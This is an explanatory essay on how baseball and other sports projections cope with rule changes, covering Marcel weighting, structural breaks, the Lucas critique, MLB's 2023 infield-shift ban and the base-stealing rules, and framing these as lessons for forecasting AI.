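# Sports forecasting models after rule changes, and what they suggest for forecasting AI

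## What a sports forecast assumes about the rules

A sports projection is a forecast of a player's or team's future statistics, based mainly on past seasons. Public projections are especially well developed in baseball, because the sport keeps detailed records and breaks down into thousands of similar events that are easy to count. Bettors use these projections, as do people who play fantasy baseball, a game in which participants draft real players and score points from their statistics. Most projection systems take roughly the last three seasons, correct for circumstances and carry the result forward.

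The method works as long as next season resembles the last few. A new rule, a livelier ball or an untried tactic can make past results a poor guide, and the forecaster then has to decide how much of the old data to use. AI forecasters face a similar decision, because they also extrapolate from past results without knowing whether the conditions behind those results will last. Sport has dated, well-measured cases in which such conditions changed and someone had recorded a forecast.

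### How forecasters build a projection

In *New MLB Rule Changes*, Cohen described the usual routine ahead of the 2023 season of Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America. The forecaster first removes the effect of ballparks from a player's past statistics, to put every season in the same neutral setting. The forecaster then averages those seasons, giving more weight to recent ones, and makes any corrections they believe in. Last, they adjust for the ballparks and opponents the player will face next season. A hitter who moves from Miami, where the park favours pitchers, to Colorado, where it favours hitters, will therefore get a higher home-run projection without having improved.

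Baseball-Reference's *Neutralized and Converted Stats* defines "neutral" by convention as an average park, a 162-game season and 688 runs per team, about the historical average since 1900. The site previously used 750 runs but lowered the figure because it was well above that average.

The averaging step is easiest to see in Marcel, a deliberately crude system by the analyst Tom Tango, who posts as TangoTiger and took the name from a monkey in the sitcom *Friends*. TangoTiger (2003), in *Marcel, The Monkey, Forecasting System*, gave a hitter's last three seasons weights of 5, 4 and 3 and added the league average with a weight of 2. The league average counts as 600 plate appearances (turns at bat). In the notation of Powers (2024), in *Projections*, a set of university lecture notes, the core of the system is

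projection = (5·n₁·x₁ + 4·n₂·x₂ + 3·n₃·x₃ + 2·600·μ) / (5·n₁ + 4·n₂ + 3·n₃ + 2·600)

where x₁ is the player's rate of success last season, n₁ the number of plate appearances behind it, x₂ and x₃ the rates in the two seasons before, and μ the league mean.

A hypothetical player stole 20 bases last season, 18 the season before and 15 the season before that, with 600 plate appearances each time. (A runner steals a base by advancing while the pitcher throws to the batter.) The weighted average is (5×20 + 4×18 + 3×15) / 12 = 217 / 12, or 18.1 steals. If the average hitter steals 8 bases per 600 plate appearances, adding that with its weight of 2 gives (217 + 16) / 14 = 16.6.

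The drop from 18.1 to 16.6 comes from the pull towards the league mean. A player with an above-average record has probably been somewhat lucky as well as fast, and next year's luck will be ordinary on average. The pull should be weaker when there is more evidence. The league mean makes up 14% of the projection for a player with 1,800 plate appearances over three years, but half for a player with only 300. In Powers's view, a forecaster who ignores sample size has missed the fundamental job of a projection.

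*The 2004 Marcels* (TangoTiger, 2004) added an estimate of playing time, which is half of last season's plate appearances, plus a tenth of those from the season before, plus 200. This gives the invented player 560 plate appearances and so 15.5 steals. The method also adjusts forecasts slightly for age, upwards for players under 29 and downwards for players over 29. The final step resets all the forecasts to the league average of the season just finished.

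TangoTiger called the Marcel forecasts "the minimum level of competence that you should expect from any forecaster", but they are hard to beat. For the 28 players with the most erratic records, Marcel did better than six more elaborate systems. However, TangoTiger published the formula only after the season being forecast had ended, and conceded that this was not quite fair.

### Where the rules enter the arithmetic

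The formula has no term for the rules, but they affect nearly every number that goes into it. Averaging the steals from the three past seasons (20, 18 and 15) makes sense only if stealing was about equally hard in each. A column in RotoWire's Z Files series, written before the 2024 season, calls this an inherent assumption of weighted averages and adds that it is never strictly true, because weather and schedules vary. Small variations like these mostly widen the error. The problem is worse if a rule made stealing easier just before the latest season, because the 20 might then be a weaker performance than the 18, and the formula would still give it the largest weight.

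The weights also come from past data. TangoTiger picked 5/4/3 because it fitted best. Powers explains that how quickly the weights should decline depends on how noisy the statistic is and how fast players' talent changes from year to year. After a large rule change, old seasons become less informative, so the best weights probably decline more steeply than 5/4/3. But nobody can estimate the new weights until several seasons have been played under the new rule.

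The formula also resets to last season's league average, which assumes that the league environment (the league-wide level of a statistic) will stay the same. If a new rule raises everyone's steals by 40%, the invented player should steal 23.3 bases per 600 plate appearances, but the formula still gives 16.6. Every other player's projection is too low in the same proportion. TangoTiger considered a milder version of this problem, the unusual 1987 season, and thought it "no big deal for the most part" because it would affect most players about equally. That is reasonable for drafting a fantasy team, since a uniform shift doesn't change how players rank. It doesn't hold for forecasting how many steals there will be, or when the rule helps some runners more than others.

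Baseball-Reference's neutral setting adjusts for parks and the amount of scoring but, according to the site, not for changing tactics such as the bunt or the stolen base. A player who stole 15 bases when managers rarely let anyone run still has 15 after the adjustment.

Some of the forecasting procedure still works after a rule change. Luck still evens out, so it remains right to pull a player's projection towards the mean, provided the forecaster has the new mean. Fast runners will generally still be fast. The error comes from applying these facts to a baseline set under the old rules. For this reason, Cohen warned readers that the 2023 projections would be less accurate than usual, saying that good ones need "a fairly stable environment".

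### Structural breaks and regimes

In statistics, a structural break is a point in time after which the relation a model learned from past data no longer holds. A regime is the period between two breaks, when a single fitted model works. One unusual season is not enough to establish a break, because unusual seasons also happen by chance.

Whether a change counts as a break also depends on the model. When a baseball player moves from Miami to Colorado, a forecast that ignores ballparks becomes much less accurate, while one that accounts for them stays about as accurate as before.

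Whalen, Matthews and Mills (2024), in *Empirical Determination of Baseball Eras*, looked for breaks in league averages of home runs, strikeouts, walks and steals per game from the start of the twentieth century to 2021, without specifying dates in advance. Their procedure compares the averages before and after each possible date, across all four statistics together, and keeps the dates where the difference is too large to attribute to chance. They found four shifts in the averages, in 1924, 1954, 1993 and 2009.

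A forecaster who uses three seasons to project a fourth is exposed to each break for three years in a row, so four breaks in some 120 seasons affect forecasts for 12 seasons, or about one in ten. That count includes only breaks large enough to show up league-wide. The dates are also less certain than they look. Groothuis, Rotthoff and Strazicich (2017) studied measures of batting one at a time in *Structural Breaks in the Game* and put the breaks in average slugging (a measure of power hitting) at 1921 and 1992.

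The date of a change is little help in finding its cause. Home runs per game rose 23% from 1992 to 1993, and Whalen and colleagues can point to performance-enhancing drugs and to two new teams that thinned out the talent, but they can't tell how much each contributed. Causes have been easier to identify in football. Palacios-Huerta (2004), in *Structural changes during a century of the world’s most popular sport*, could trace most of the breaks in a century of results to specific events and rule changes.

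### Direct effect and strategic response

A rule change has two kinds of effect. The direct effect is what would happen if everyone kept playing exactly as before. The strategic response is the further change that occurs as players and teams change their choices.

The law professor Michael Dorf distinguished a rule's direct effect from the tactical responses to it when the National Basketball Association (NBA) legalised zone defence, in which defenders guard areas of the court instead of individual opponents. The league had banned zone defence to stop defences from ganging up on the best scorers. According to Dorf (2001), in *The Importance of Accounting for Tactical Responses to Rules*, coaches responded with the isolation play, in which four attackers stood idle on one side while the star took on a single defender on the other. The ban did give stars more room, but it also slowed the game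 and bored the audience it was meant to please.

Players' responses to a rule change can completely cancel its direct effect. The early NBA tried to curb very tall players with what became known as the Mikan rule, which kept them from standing close to the basket. The statistical analysis in *Strategic Offsetting Behavior in the NBA* strongly suggests that the rule failed because defenders shifted their efforts.

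Football's move from two points for a win to three is a purer case. The new rule changed the league table directly, but it could change the number of goals only by changing how teams played. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's *Sabotage in Tournaments* compared teams' behaviour in their league with the same teams' behaviour in a competition that kept its old incentives. It found that teams attacked more under the new rule, but also put much more effort into disrupting opponents and became more conservative once ahead, and that they scored no more on balance. In Spain, del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons (2010), in *The effect of incentives on sabotage*, found that leading teams were more likely to commit red-card offences after the change. The lack of extra goals may be specific to the leagues that Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied, since pooled results from 35 countries show more goals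 under three points. Either way, a forecaster using only the old relation between attacking and scoring would have missed the extra fouling.

### The Lucas critique

Economists know this problem through Robert Lucas, whose argument of 1976 now goes by the name of the Lucas critique. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, started from the form that most economic models shared:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

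Here y is the state of the economy, x the government's policy, ε random shocks, and θ numbers that the modeller estimates from past data. To judge a new policy, modellers changed x and held θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, so θ changes when the policy rule changes. In baseball, θ would include how often a runner on first base tries to steal second, which runners and coaches settled on under the old rules.

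Lucas showed that the error can be large, using the example of a government that sometimes offers firms a tax credit on new machines. The standard method treated every credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a strong reason to buy now. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated that investment would rise about 4.5 times as much as the standard method estimated. He thought more realistic delays would lower the ratio somewhat.

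Lucas wrote that the critique is "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. Behaviour usually adapts slowly, and models that are re-estimated often and give old data little weight can track it. Marcel's declining weights work in much the same way, which helps explain why so simple a system holds up in ordinary years, but both approaches handle sudden changes badly.

Lucas also held that people's responses are more predictable when the change is a rule that everyone has discussed and understood than when it is a series of unannounced decisions. When the rule is understood, forecasters and the people they are forecasting at least agree on what has changed.

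Lucas's argument concerns people who already choose well and adjust when policy changes. Coaches often have not yet found the best play under the current rules, so a sport can shift even when its rules stay the same. He allowed for something similar in a footnote, granting that new technology also makes the model's parameters, θ, drift.

### Four kinds of change

A forecaster's options for handling a break depend on its source, which can be an announced rule, changed equipment or conditions, a new tactic, or rivals copying a tactic that someone else has already shown to work.

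Forecasters know the date and wording of an announced rule change in advance, so they can start work before any game is played under it. In 1925 football's lawmakers cut from three to two the number of opponents an attacker needed in front of him to stay onside. Later analysis of British league results found a break in the average margin of victory in that year. Baseball's 2023 ban on infield shifts, which crowd fielders onto one side of the diamond, is another example of an announced change.

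Changes to equipment or conditions can be harder to see, and leagues do not always announce them. In 2021, 10 of the 30 MLB parks stored baseballs in humidors, which hold the balls at a steady humidity; in 2022 all of them did. BaseballHQ's *Baselining our approach to projecting 2023* therefore uses one season of data to estimate each park's influence, instead of the three its author had always used. For the 20 parks that had just added humidors, three seasons would have mixed two years without them and one year with them. The single-season estimates are noisier, but all their data come from the same conditions.

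Tactics can change without any decision by a league. Around 1920, Babe Ruth began hitting home runs at a rate never seen before in baseball, by swinging hard when other batters tried to place the ball. Past league averages gave no sign that this would happen. Basketball teams took up the three-point shot under unchanged rules. Slow Boring's *Pro sports leagues should be more open to change* attributes this to players and coaches learning over time that it was the best way to win.

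A new tactic makes the inventor's past seasons a poor guide to future performance. Copying by rivals is a separate change, which makes their past seasons a poor guide too and shifts the league average towards which a projection pulls each player. Whalen and colleagues found that the spread of their four statistics shifted in 1919, five years before the average level did. They attribute this to Ruth and perhaps a few others pulling away first, with the rest following once they saw the benefit. The effect of copying can't be cleanly separated from other changes in this case, because baseball had also just altered how it used balls in games, which made hard swinging more effective. But the order of events is useful to forecasters, because the new style showed in the gap between players for a few years before it moved the average much.

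## Estimating a rule's direct effect before it takes force: baseball's ban on infield shifts

MLB announced its ban on infield shifts in September 2022, and teams played the first games under it at the end of March 2023. Forecasters therefore had six months to work with the exact wording, and they had eight seasons of camera data on where fielders had stood. They also knew that the ban would affect left-handed batters far more than right-handed ones, so analysts could later check the forecasts by using right-handed batters as a comparison group.

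### The shift and what the rule forbade

A baseball team has four infielders, and traditionally two stand on each side of second base. Many batters pull the ball, which means a left-hander hits it to the right side of the field and a right-hander to the left. In an infield shift, a team that expects this moves a third infielder to the pull side, often onto the outfield grass, where he has more time to reach a hard-hit ball.

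*Plummeting Batting Averages Are Due to Far More Than Infield Shifting* (Pavitt, 2024) dates the first evidence of the infield shift to 1877, but the tactic became routine only after the Tampa Bay Rays adopted it in the late 2000s and other teams followed. The Butler Eagle reported that the data company Sports Info Solutions counted 2,349 shifts on balls in play in 2011 and 66,961 in 2022. According to *A Shift in BABIP* (Zola, 2023), left-handed batters faced a shift in 61.8% of their plate appearances in 2022, and right-handed batters in 21.7%.

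Analysts usually measure the shift's effect by batting average on balls in play, or BABIP, the share of balls hit into the field (home runs excluded) that become hits. Pavitt puts the 2022 figure at .273 against a full shift and .298 against none, a gap of about 25 points (thousandths). The gap isn't a clean measure of the shift's effect, because teams chose whom to shift against. It also hides a large difference between left- and right-handers. Against a left-hander, the shortstop, who has the widest range of any infielder, guarded the open side alone. The first baseman guarded it against a right-hander, and he has to stay near his base to take throws. Figures by the analyst Russell Carleton, which Pavitt reproduces, show right-handers losing 36 points on ground balls they pulled into a shift and gaining 39 on ground balls they hit elsewhere.

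The new rule (MLB, 2022) requires two infielders on each side of second base when the pitcher releases the ball. All four must have both feet within the outer edge of the infield, and they may not swap sides without a substitution. Teams can still "shade", which means moving infielders towards the pull side without crossing second base. A shortstop one step from the base still covers the middle of the field. Teams can no longer put a third infielder on the pull side or one in the shallow outfield.

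### Four ways to adjust a projection

A forecaster could leave the model unchanged, apply the same correction to all left-handed hitters, recompute each hitter's past results as if nobody had shifted, or use results from the minor leagues, where MLB had already tried the rule.

Before the season, Cohen, whose own system averages other people's projections, surveyed seven projection makers, six of whom planned to adjust for the new rules. Derek Carty, who makes the projection system THE BAT, argued that getting the direction of the effects right would improve accuracy somewhat overall, even if a forecaster didn't foresee every consequence. Mike Podhorzer couldn't see why anyone would want projections that ignored the rules, though he doubted that anyone, himself included, would get the exact effects right. Todd Zola meant to concentrate on stolen bases and on the hitters most exposed to the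 shift. He wrote in a RotoWire column that doing nothing felt lazy but that bad adjustments could do harm.

Dan Szymborski, who makes the ZiPS projections, declined to adjust them for the ban. He disliked adding "wild guesses" because users would then get an unknown mix of evidence and adjustment. He preferred them to know that something was missing and to allow for it themselves. He also doubted that the ban would bring back the infields of the 1970s. He suggested that shortstops might stand right at the edge of second base, or that a defender might already be running when the pitch came, as receivers do in American football.

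Each of the seven makers would publish only one set of projections, so a user who didn't know whether a set already included the ban could easily count its effect twice. The makers broadly agreed that left-handed hitters would gain, especially those who hit many ground balls, and thought the change might be dramatic for a few hitters.

Clay Davenport, who was not in the survey, used a flat correction in *Statistics projections for 2023* (Davenport, 2023). He raised left-handers' rate of singles enough to add about 10 points to their batting averages. Switch-hitters, who bat from either side, got about 7 points, which makes sense because they bat left-handed against right-handed pitchers, who are the majority. Right-handed hitters got no increase. Davenport admitted that much of this was guesswork, guided by minor-league results.

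Public figures could have supported a number of roughly that size. MLB.com's *7 numbers that should improve in 2023* lists the league's shift rate and batting averages for left- and right-handed hitters. In 2016, when teams shifted 13.6% of the time, left-handers hit .255 and right-handers .256. In 2022, when teams shifted 33.6% of the time, left-handers hit .239 and right-handers .247, so the left-handers' deficit had grown by 7 points. But the deficit was 13 points in 2020 and 4 in 2021, so the same calculation gives a correction of 3 to 12 points, depending on the end year.

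The MLB.com writer Mike Petriello tried to estimate the ban's effect by replaying each hitter's 2022 season, a method explained in *With no more shift, look for this player to rake* (2023). His main example is Corey Seager, a left-handed shortstop for the Texas Rangers who faced a shift 93% of the time. From Seager's 663 plate appearances, Petriello removed the strikeouts, walks and home runs, those without a shift, and the balls that travelled more than 220 feet, beyond any infielder's reach. That left 262 batted balls. For each one, MLB's tracking system, Statcast, estimates how often a ball hit that hard, at that height and in that direction becomes a hit against an ordinary defence. If Seager made an out on a ball that normally becomes a hit 47% of the time, he gets 0.47 of a hit in the replay. If he singled through the empty left side on a ball that would get past a normal infield only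 32% of the time, he loses 0.68 of a hit.

The fractions added up to 80 hits for Seager on these balls, compared with the 60 he actually had. With the extra hits, his batting average would have been .278 instead of .245, and his on-base percentage, the share of plate appearances in which a batter reaches base, would have been .347 instead of .317. Petriello expected Seager to gain the most, followed by Kyle Schwarber and Carlos Santana with 12 extra hits each, according to *No more shift could mean quite a few more hits for these batters* (2023).

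Some hitters who seemed certain to benefit were not among the projected gainers. Joey Gallo faced a shift in 90% of his plate appearances, but Petriello estimated a gain of zero because Gallo mostly struck out, walked or hit the ball over the infield. Matt Olson had faced shifts at least 80% of the time for four years, but in 2022 he had already done well on hard ground balls hit into them. The replay estimates only the direct effect, and Petriello warned that some hitters would change their swings and that teams would still position their fielders cleverly within the rules.

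Minor-league evidence suggested the ban would have almost no effect. In mid-2021, MLB began requiring two infielders on each side of second base in Double-A, the second-highest level of the minors. Baseball America's *Banning Shifts Had Almost No Effect On Batted Ball Outcomes in the Minors* gives Double-A's batting average on balls in play (BABIP) as .305 in 2019, .308 in the second half of 2021 and .311 in 2022. When MLB extended the restrictions to two lower levels in 2022, BABIP there fell by 6 or 7 points. Double-A managers said the hits gained and lost had evened out. Baseball America warned that minor-league teams had shifted less than major-league teams, so the majors might see a bigger change.

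Some analysts reached a similar view by thinking about how teams would respond. Kennedy-Shaffer (2024), in *The Effects of Major League Baseball's Ban on Infield Shifts*, cites Carleton and Rob Arthur (in "The Shift Ban Won't Work"), who argued in 2022 that legal shading and different pitching would make up for some of what defences lost.

### What happened to left-handers

The league's batting average on balls in play rose from .290 in 2022 to .297 in 2023. We can't attribute the whole rise to the ban, because MLB also introduced a pitch clock and larger bases that year, and weather and baseballs vary from season to season. Lee Kennedy-Shaffer, a biostatistician at Yale, used difference-in-differences to isolate the ban's effect. This method subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group. Right-handed batters were the closest to an unaffected group. The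 study used only plate appearances with nobody on base, when shifts were most common.

| BABIP, bases empty | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-handed batters | .275 | .287 | +.012 |
| Right-handed batters | .291 | .294 | +.003 |
| Estimated effect of the ban | | | +.009 |

The estimate is (.287 − .275) − (.294 − .291) = .009, or 9 points. The same calculation also gives a 9-point rise in on-base percentage. The first estimate assumes that left-handers would have gained the same 3 points as right-handers if MLB had changed nothing. Nobody can observe that, but Kennedy-Shaffer ran the calculation on earlier pairs of seasons, back to 2015, when there was no ban and the answer should be zero. The results were scattered around zero and mostly small. Those for 2021 and 2022 were negative, so left-handers may still have been losing ground to right-handers, in which case 9 points is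 too low.

Right-handers faced some shifts too, so the ban could have changed their results, and the method would then subtract part of the effect it's meant to measure. The estimate also uses only roughly 28,000 left-handed balls in play a year, so chance could easily move it by 5 points.

Left-handers kept nearly all of their advantage in 2024, when the difference-in-differences estimate against 2023 was −0.001. A larger drop would have suggested that teams had needed a year to find ways round the rule. The gain also appears in left-handers' batting average on ground balls to the pull side, which was .184 in 2026, against .147 in 2022. *Lefty batters are dominating in 2026* (2026) reports that this average has not been below .179 since the ban.

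A writer at North Side Baseball had predicted that right-handers would get more hits too, since the rule also kept shortstops off the outfield grass, and later admitted to having been "way, way wrong". In 2023, 76.4% of right-handers' pulled ground balls became outs, the highest rate in more than 20 years of data, even though they were hitting those balls slightly harder than before. Carleton's pre-ban figures on right-handers and the shift had given some indication of this.

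### How far to trust one player's estimate

Difference-in-differences estimates an average effect for a group. Teams and fantasy players also want estimates for individual hitters, so Kennedy-Shaffer used the synthetic control method, which compares a player with a weighted average of other players. The candidates for the comparison were 58 hitters who had faced a shift in at most 15% of their bases-empty plate appearances in 2022. For each heavily shifted hitter, a program chose the weights that made the candidates' combined past record most like his, with no weight negative and all of them adding up to 1.

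Seager's match for on-base percentage was 63% Starling Marte and 37% Carlos Correa. Combining their 2023 on-base percentages in the same proportions gives .305, an estimate of what Seager's would have been under the old rules. His actual figure was .390, so the estimated effect of the ban is 85 points. To see how often the method produces an effect this large by chance, Kennedy-Shaffer applied it to each of the 58 hitters who had rarely faced shifts. None had an estimated effect as large as Seager's. The p-value is therefore 1 in 59, or .017, the smallest this test can give.

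That is good evidence that something unusual happened to Seager in 2023, but the ban can hardly have caused all of it. Over his 663 plate appearances in 2022, a gain of 85 points means reaching base 56 more times. He hit only 262 balls that year on which a shift could have mattered, and 60 of them became hits. Another 56 hits would have raised his average on those balls to .443, but the replay, which uses typical results against an ordinary defence, gives about .305. The ban couldn't plausibly have added enough walks to make up the difference either.

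The comparison player also looks too weak. His on-base percentage of .305 is 12 points below the real Seager's in 2022, when Seager faced the shift, although right-handers as a group had improved by 6 points with the bases empty. Because the comparison player combines only two men, a poor year by either one makes the ban look more helpful to Seager. Seager's batting average was also likely to recover without the ban. He had hit .306 over 2020 and 2021 combined, according to Sports Info Solutions' *Corey Seager And Others Who Should Benefit From The Shift Ban*, so an ordinary three-year projection would have been higher than his 2022 average of .245.

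When Kennedy-Shaffer extended the analysis to 2024, the estimates for Seager and Olson were both close to zero, though Olson's had been 75 points the year before. Fielders or pitchers may have adapted to the two hitters, or the 2023 estimates may have been mostly luck. Petriello's estimate of 30 points looks like a much better guess for Seager than either 85 or zero.

The results are easier to interpret for hitters as a group. Across the 30 hitters who had faced shifts at least 75% of the time, the estimated gains in on-base percentage averaged about 20 points, and they tended to be larger for those who had faced more shifts. The group's gains persisted in 2024, although individual hitters' estimates changed a great deal.

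Individual forecasts fared poorly by the same measure. The table covers the heavily shifted hitters for whom Petriello published a number.

| Hitter | Extra hits in Petriello's replay of 2022 | Kennedy-Shaffer's estimated gain in on-base percentage, 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Corey Seager | 20 | 85 |
| Kyle Schwarber | 12 | 18 |
| Carlos Santana | 12 | −4 |
| Salvador Perez | 9 | −20 |
| Rowdy Tellez | 8 | −24 |
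| Yordan Alvarez | 7 | 15 |
| Cavan Biggio | 7 | 15 |
| Kyle Tucker | 6 | 47 |
| Max Muncy | 5 | 5 |
| Max Kepler | 4 | 23 |
| Joey Gallo | 0 | −1 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.5, but without Seager it is slightly negative. MLB.com's later list, *Statcast tracks banning of shift*, names the 11 hitters who gained the most hits in 2023, with José Ramírez first at 24, and includes none of the replay's top three. Both columns are noisy, so the replay may still have been right about which hitters the shift hurt, but one season of results could not confirm it.

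### The line drives

An analyst at Baseball Prospectus (2023) trained a model on 2021 and 2022 data to predict, from the speed, angle and location of each batted ball, whether it would become a hit, and then applied the model to 2023. About 750 more balls became hits than the model predicted under the old defences, and left-handers hit 500 of them. Of those 500, 273 were line drives and only about 122 were ground balls. Much of the discussion before the ban had concerned ground balls, and the analyst would also have expected more ground balls than line drives.

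The rule on depth is the likely explanation. Second basemen had been standing in shallow right field, where they caught low line drives that had been hits for most of baseball history. Sending them back to the infield dirt reopened that space. Line drives are also worth more than ground balls, because many go for two bases while a ground ball usually yields one. Davenport's correction added only singles, so it would have missed the extra value.

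However, it is unclear how much more the line drives mattered. In Zola's figures, left-handers' BABIP rose by 14 points on hard ground balls and by 16 on line drives to the outfield. Right-handers' BABIP did not change on hard ground balls but rose by 7 points on line drives. Subtracting right-handers' gains, as difference-in-differences would, leaves 14 points for ground balls and 9 for line drives, and hard ground balls were about twice as common. By that estimate, the original focus on ground balls was sound. The answer depends on whether right-handers' extra line-drive hits came from the ban, which also pulled in the infielders they faced, or from something else about 2023.

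### League averages fell anyway

The ban did not bring offence back for long. Early in the 2024 season, the league batting average had fallen from .248 to .242. Paine, in *Was Banning the Shift Ever Going to Help Batting Averages?*, found that the batting average on balls in play was lower with no shifts than it had been when teams shifted on a third of plate appearances. In May 2026 the league batting average was .240, according to the Miami Herald's *Who Holds the Early Advantage in the ABS Era?*.

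Paine still found that left-handers' BABIP on ground balls rose by nearly 15 points, which agrees with the other evidence, but the gain affected too little of the game to change the overall figures. Left-handers made up about 35% of batters, many of them had seldom faced shifts, and nearly a quarter of at-bats ended in a strikeout. Kennedy-Shaffer estimates that a 9-point gain for left-handers with the bases empty adds about 2 points to on-base percentage across the league, or one more runner in every 500 plate appearances. Strikeouts explain why batting averages stay low, but BABIP excludes them, so something else must have lowered it in 2024. Pavitt suspects that better outfield positioning, which the ban mostly didn't restrict, had lowered averages more than the infield shift had over the previous decade.

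Judged by league BABIP, the ban looked like a success after 2023 and a failure a year later, but the advantage it gave left-handers hardly changed. A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates of the rule's effect on the hitters it touches and of the league's overall level of hitting. If the whole league declined, Davenport's 10-point estimate could be right and his forecasts of left-handers' batting averages still too high.

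### Which method did best

Davenport's flat 10-point correction for left-handers came closest. Pavitt reports that left-handers' batting average and BABIP both rose by 10 points in 2023, and that right-handers did not decline. The match was partly luck. A 9-point effect on BABIP adds only 6 or 7 points to batting average once strikeouts are counted, so the rest of the rise in batting average must have come from other changes that year. Still, 10 was a better estimate than zero, and Davenport was right to make no correction for right-handers.

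The group average worked because handedness was a good guide to who had faced shifts, and because a group's average is far steadier than one hitter's. The BABIP of a hitter with 400 balls in play typically varies by about 23 points from luck alone, more than twice the effect of the ban. The replay used better information about each player and correctly explained why Gallo would gain nothing, but the effects it estimated for individual hitters were too small to detect in a single season. A sensible compromise would have been to scale the group average by how often each hitter had faced a shift, which is close to Zola's plan to focus on the extremes.

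The minor-league trials were the worst guide to the rule's effect on left-handers, although they were experiments with the actual rule. The published figures combined all batters, in leagues where shifts were already less common. An effect of a few points in a combined figure is smaller than the ordinary variation. In the Arizona Fall League, a short autumn competition for prospects, BABIP fell from .327 in 2018 to .313 in 2019 with no restrictions in place. Baseball America's tables might have been more informative if they had separated left-handers from right-handers.

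Szymborski's refusal to adjust for the ban did his users little harm in most cases. For a left-hander with 400 balls in play, 9 points is fewer than four hits in a season. He was also right that teams would not return to traditional positions. By Zola's count, they shaded against left-handers in 43.7% of plate appearances in 2023. But the shading didn't cancel the gain, and the direction of the correction he left out was never much in doubt.

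All these methods worked better because hitters barely responded to the ban. Sports Illustrated's *Banning the Shift Has Not Changed How Baseball Is Played* compares the two seasons before the ban with the two after it. The batting average on ground balls rose from .241 to .248, yet the share of batted balls hit on the ground fell slightly, from 42.9% to 42.4%, because hitters still preferred to aim for home runs. An estimate that assumed unchanged behaviour was therefore nearly complete. That was not true for stolen bases, because runners decide how often to try.

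## Forecasting how teams will respond: stolen bases and kickoffs

MLB also changed the rules on base-stealing in 2023, and steals rose 41%, from 2,486 to 3,503, according to the Associated Press. Most of the increase came from runners trying more often. Forecasts that held behaviour fixed had worked well for the shift ban, but here they would have missed nearly all of the increase. Teams' response was harder to forecast when the National Football League (NFL) redesigned the kickoff in 2024. Teams had two options of almost equal value, and the league's forecast of which they would choose was badly wrong.

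### Three changes that helped runners

A runner on first base takes a few steps towards second before the pitch, and the pitcher keeps him close by throwing to first or stepping off the slab he pitches from. MLB calls each of these a disengagement. Since 2023 it has limited pitchers to two per plate appearance, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported when the league announced the rules. A pitcher may try a third throw, but the runner is awarded the next base if he gets back safely.

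In 2023 the pitch clock gave the pitcher 15 seconds with the bases empty and 20 with a runner on. Baseball America's *Stolen Bases Are Artificially Boosted This Year* (2023) explains that this makes the pitcher and catcher agree on a pitch faster. Some runners also get a head start by watching the clock run down. The bases also grew from 15 to 18 inches square, which shortened the run between them by 4.5 inches.

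The larger bases attracted a lot of attention, but hardly anyone expected them to have much effect. MLB's own page, *Base Sizes (2023 rule change)*, predicted a "modest impact" on success rates, and most of the projection makers in Cohen's survey also thought the change was small. Triple-A, the highest level of the minor leagues, had already used the larger bases in 2021, and *MLB announces experimental rules to be tested during 2022 Minor League season* reported only a modest rise in successful steals.

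Steals increased in Triple-A a year later, after it added the limit on disengagements. In the western of its two leagues, attempts rose 31%, from 0.89 to 1.16 per team per game, and the success rate from 75.4% to 77.6%, according to Mets360. Mets360 credits the limit, calling it the only significant change, although Triple-A was also testing a pitch clock in 2022. Across all the minors, Baseball America's *What the Minor League Data Says About New MLB Rules Changes* counted 1.4 attempts per team per game, up 26% from 1.11 in 2019.

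Davenport made a very similar adjustment, raising every player's stolen-base attempts by 25% and lowering their caught-stealing rates. Zola was more cautious in his RotoWire column. He treated the minor-league increase as the most that MLB could expect, and sorted players into those who would never run, those who would run under any rules, and a middle group whom the rules might sway. His largest increase was three steals, or about 12%, for some players already projected in the mid-20s.

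### What happened to attempts and success rates

The stolen-base success rate rose from 75.4% in 2022 to 80.2% in 2023, the highest ever. Dividing steals by success rates gives about 3,300 attempts in 2022 and 4,370 in 2023, an increase of 32%, so the minor-league figure was a good estimate rather than an upper limit.

If runners had made only 3,300 attempts in 2023 and succeeded 80.2% of the time, they would have stolen about 2,640 bases, 6% more than the year before. Even if all 3,300 attempts had succeeded, the total would have been 200 short of the actual number. Teams' decision to run more often therefore added many more stolen bases than the higher success rate did.

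The following table extends the comparison to later seasons. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from RotoWire's *Collette Calls* (2025), and the 2026 figures are part-season totals from StatMuse's *2 or more stolen bases MLB this regular season* (2026).

| Season | Attempts per team per game | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.68 | 75.4% |
| 2023 | 0.90 | 80.2% |
| 2024 | 0.94 | 79.0% |
| 2025 (projected during the season) | 0.91 | 77.7% |
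| 2026 (part-season) | 0.90 | 76.2% |

By 2026 the success rate was back within a percentage point of its 2022 level, but teams were still attempting steals a third more often than in 2022. Someone who looked only at success rates would conclude that the effect of the rules had nearly worn off.

### The break-even success rate

A steal is worth trying if the chance of success is high enough to outweigh the loss from being caught. Analysts measure the gain and the loss in expected runs, the average number of runs a team scores from a given situation to the end of the inning. In round numbers typical of modern MLB, a team with a runner on first and nobody out can expect 0.85 runs. If he steals second, that rises to 1.10. If he is caught, the team has one out and nobody on base, and can expect 0.25.

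Success therefore gains 0.25 runs and failure loses 0.60. With a probability of success p, the attempt breaks even when

0.25 × p = 0.60 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%. The figure depends on the score, the number of outs and the next hitter, but it usually stays around 70%.

By this arithmetic, the average attempt gained 0.04 runs at the 2022 success rate and 0.08 at the 2023 rate, so a rise of less than five percentage points in the success rate doubled the average gain.

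When a rule makes stealing easier, attempts rise because teams start taking chances they used to turn down. Suppose a league has ten chances to steal for each percentage point of success probability, up to a maximum of 80%, and teams run only when the probability is above 71%. They make 90 attempts and succeed on about 68 of them, or 75.5%. A new rule then adds three points to every chance. If teams keep running in only the same 90 situations, they steal about 71 bases, a gain of 4%. But the rule also lifts another 30 chances above 71%. If teams take those too, they make 120 attempts and steal about 92 bases, a gain of 36%.

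In this invented league the average success rate rises by only 1.5 points, because the added attempts are riskier. In MLB it rose by 4.8 points, which suggests that teams in 2023 were passing up chances they should have taken. Pitcher List also found that some teams needed time to work out the break-even rate for their players, and that success rates improved as the season went on. If teams were too cautious in 2023, we would expect attempts to rise further and the success rate to slip in 2024, and both happened.

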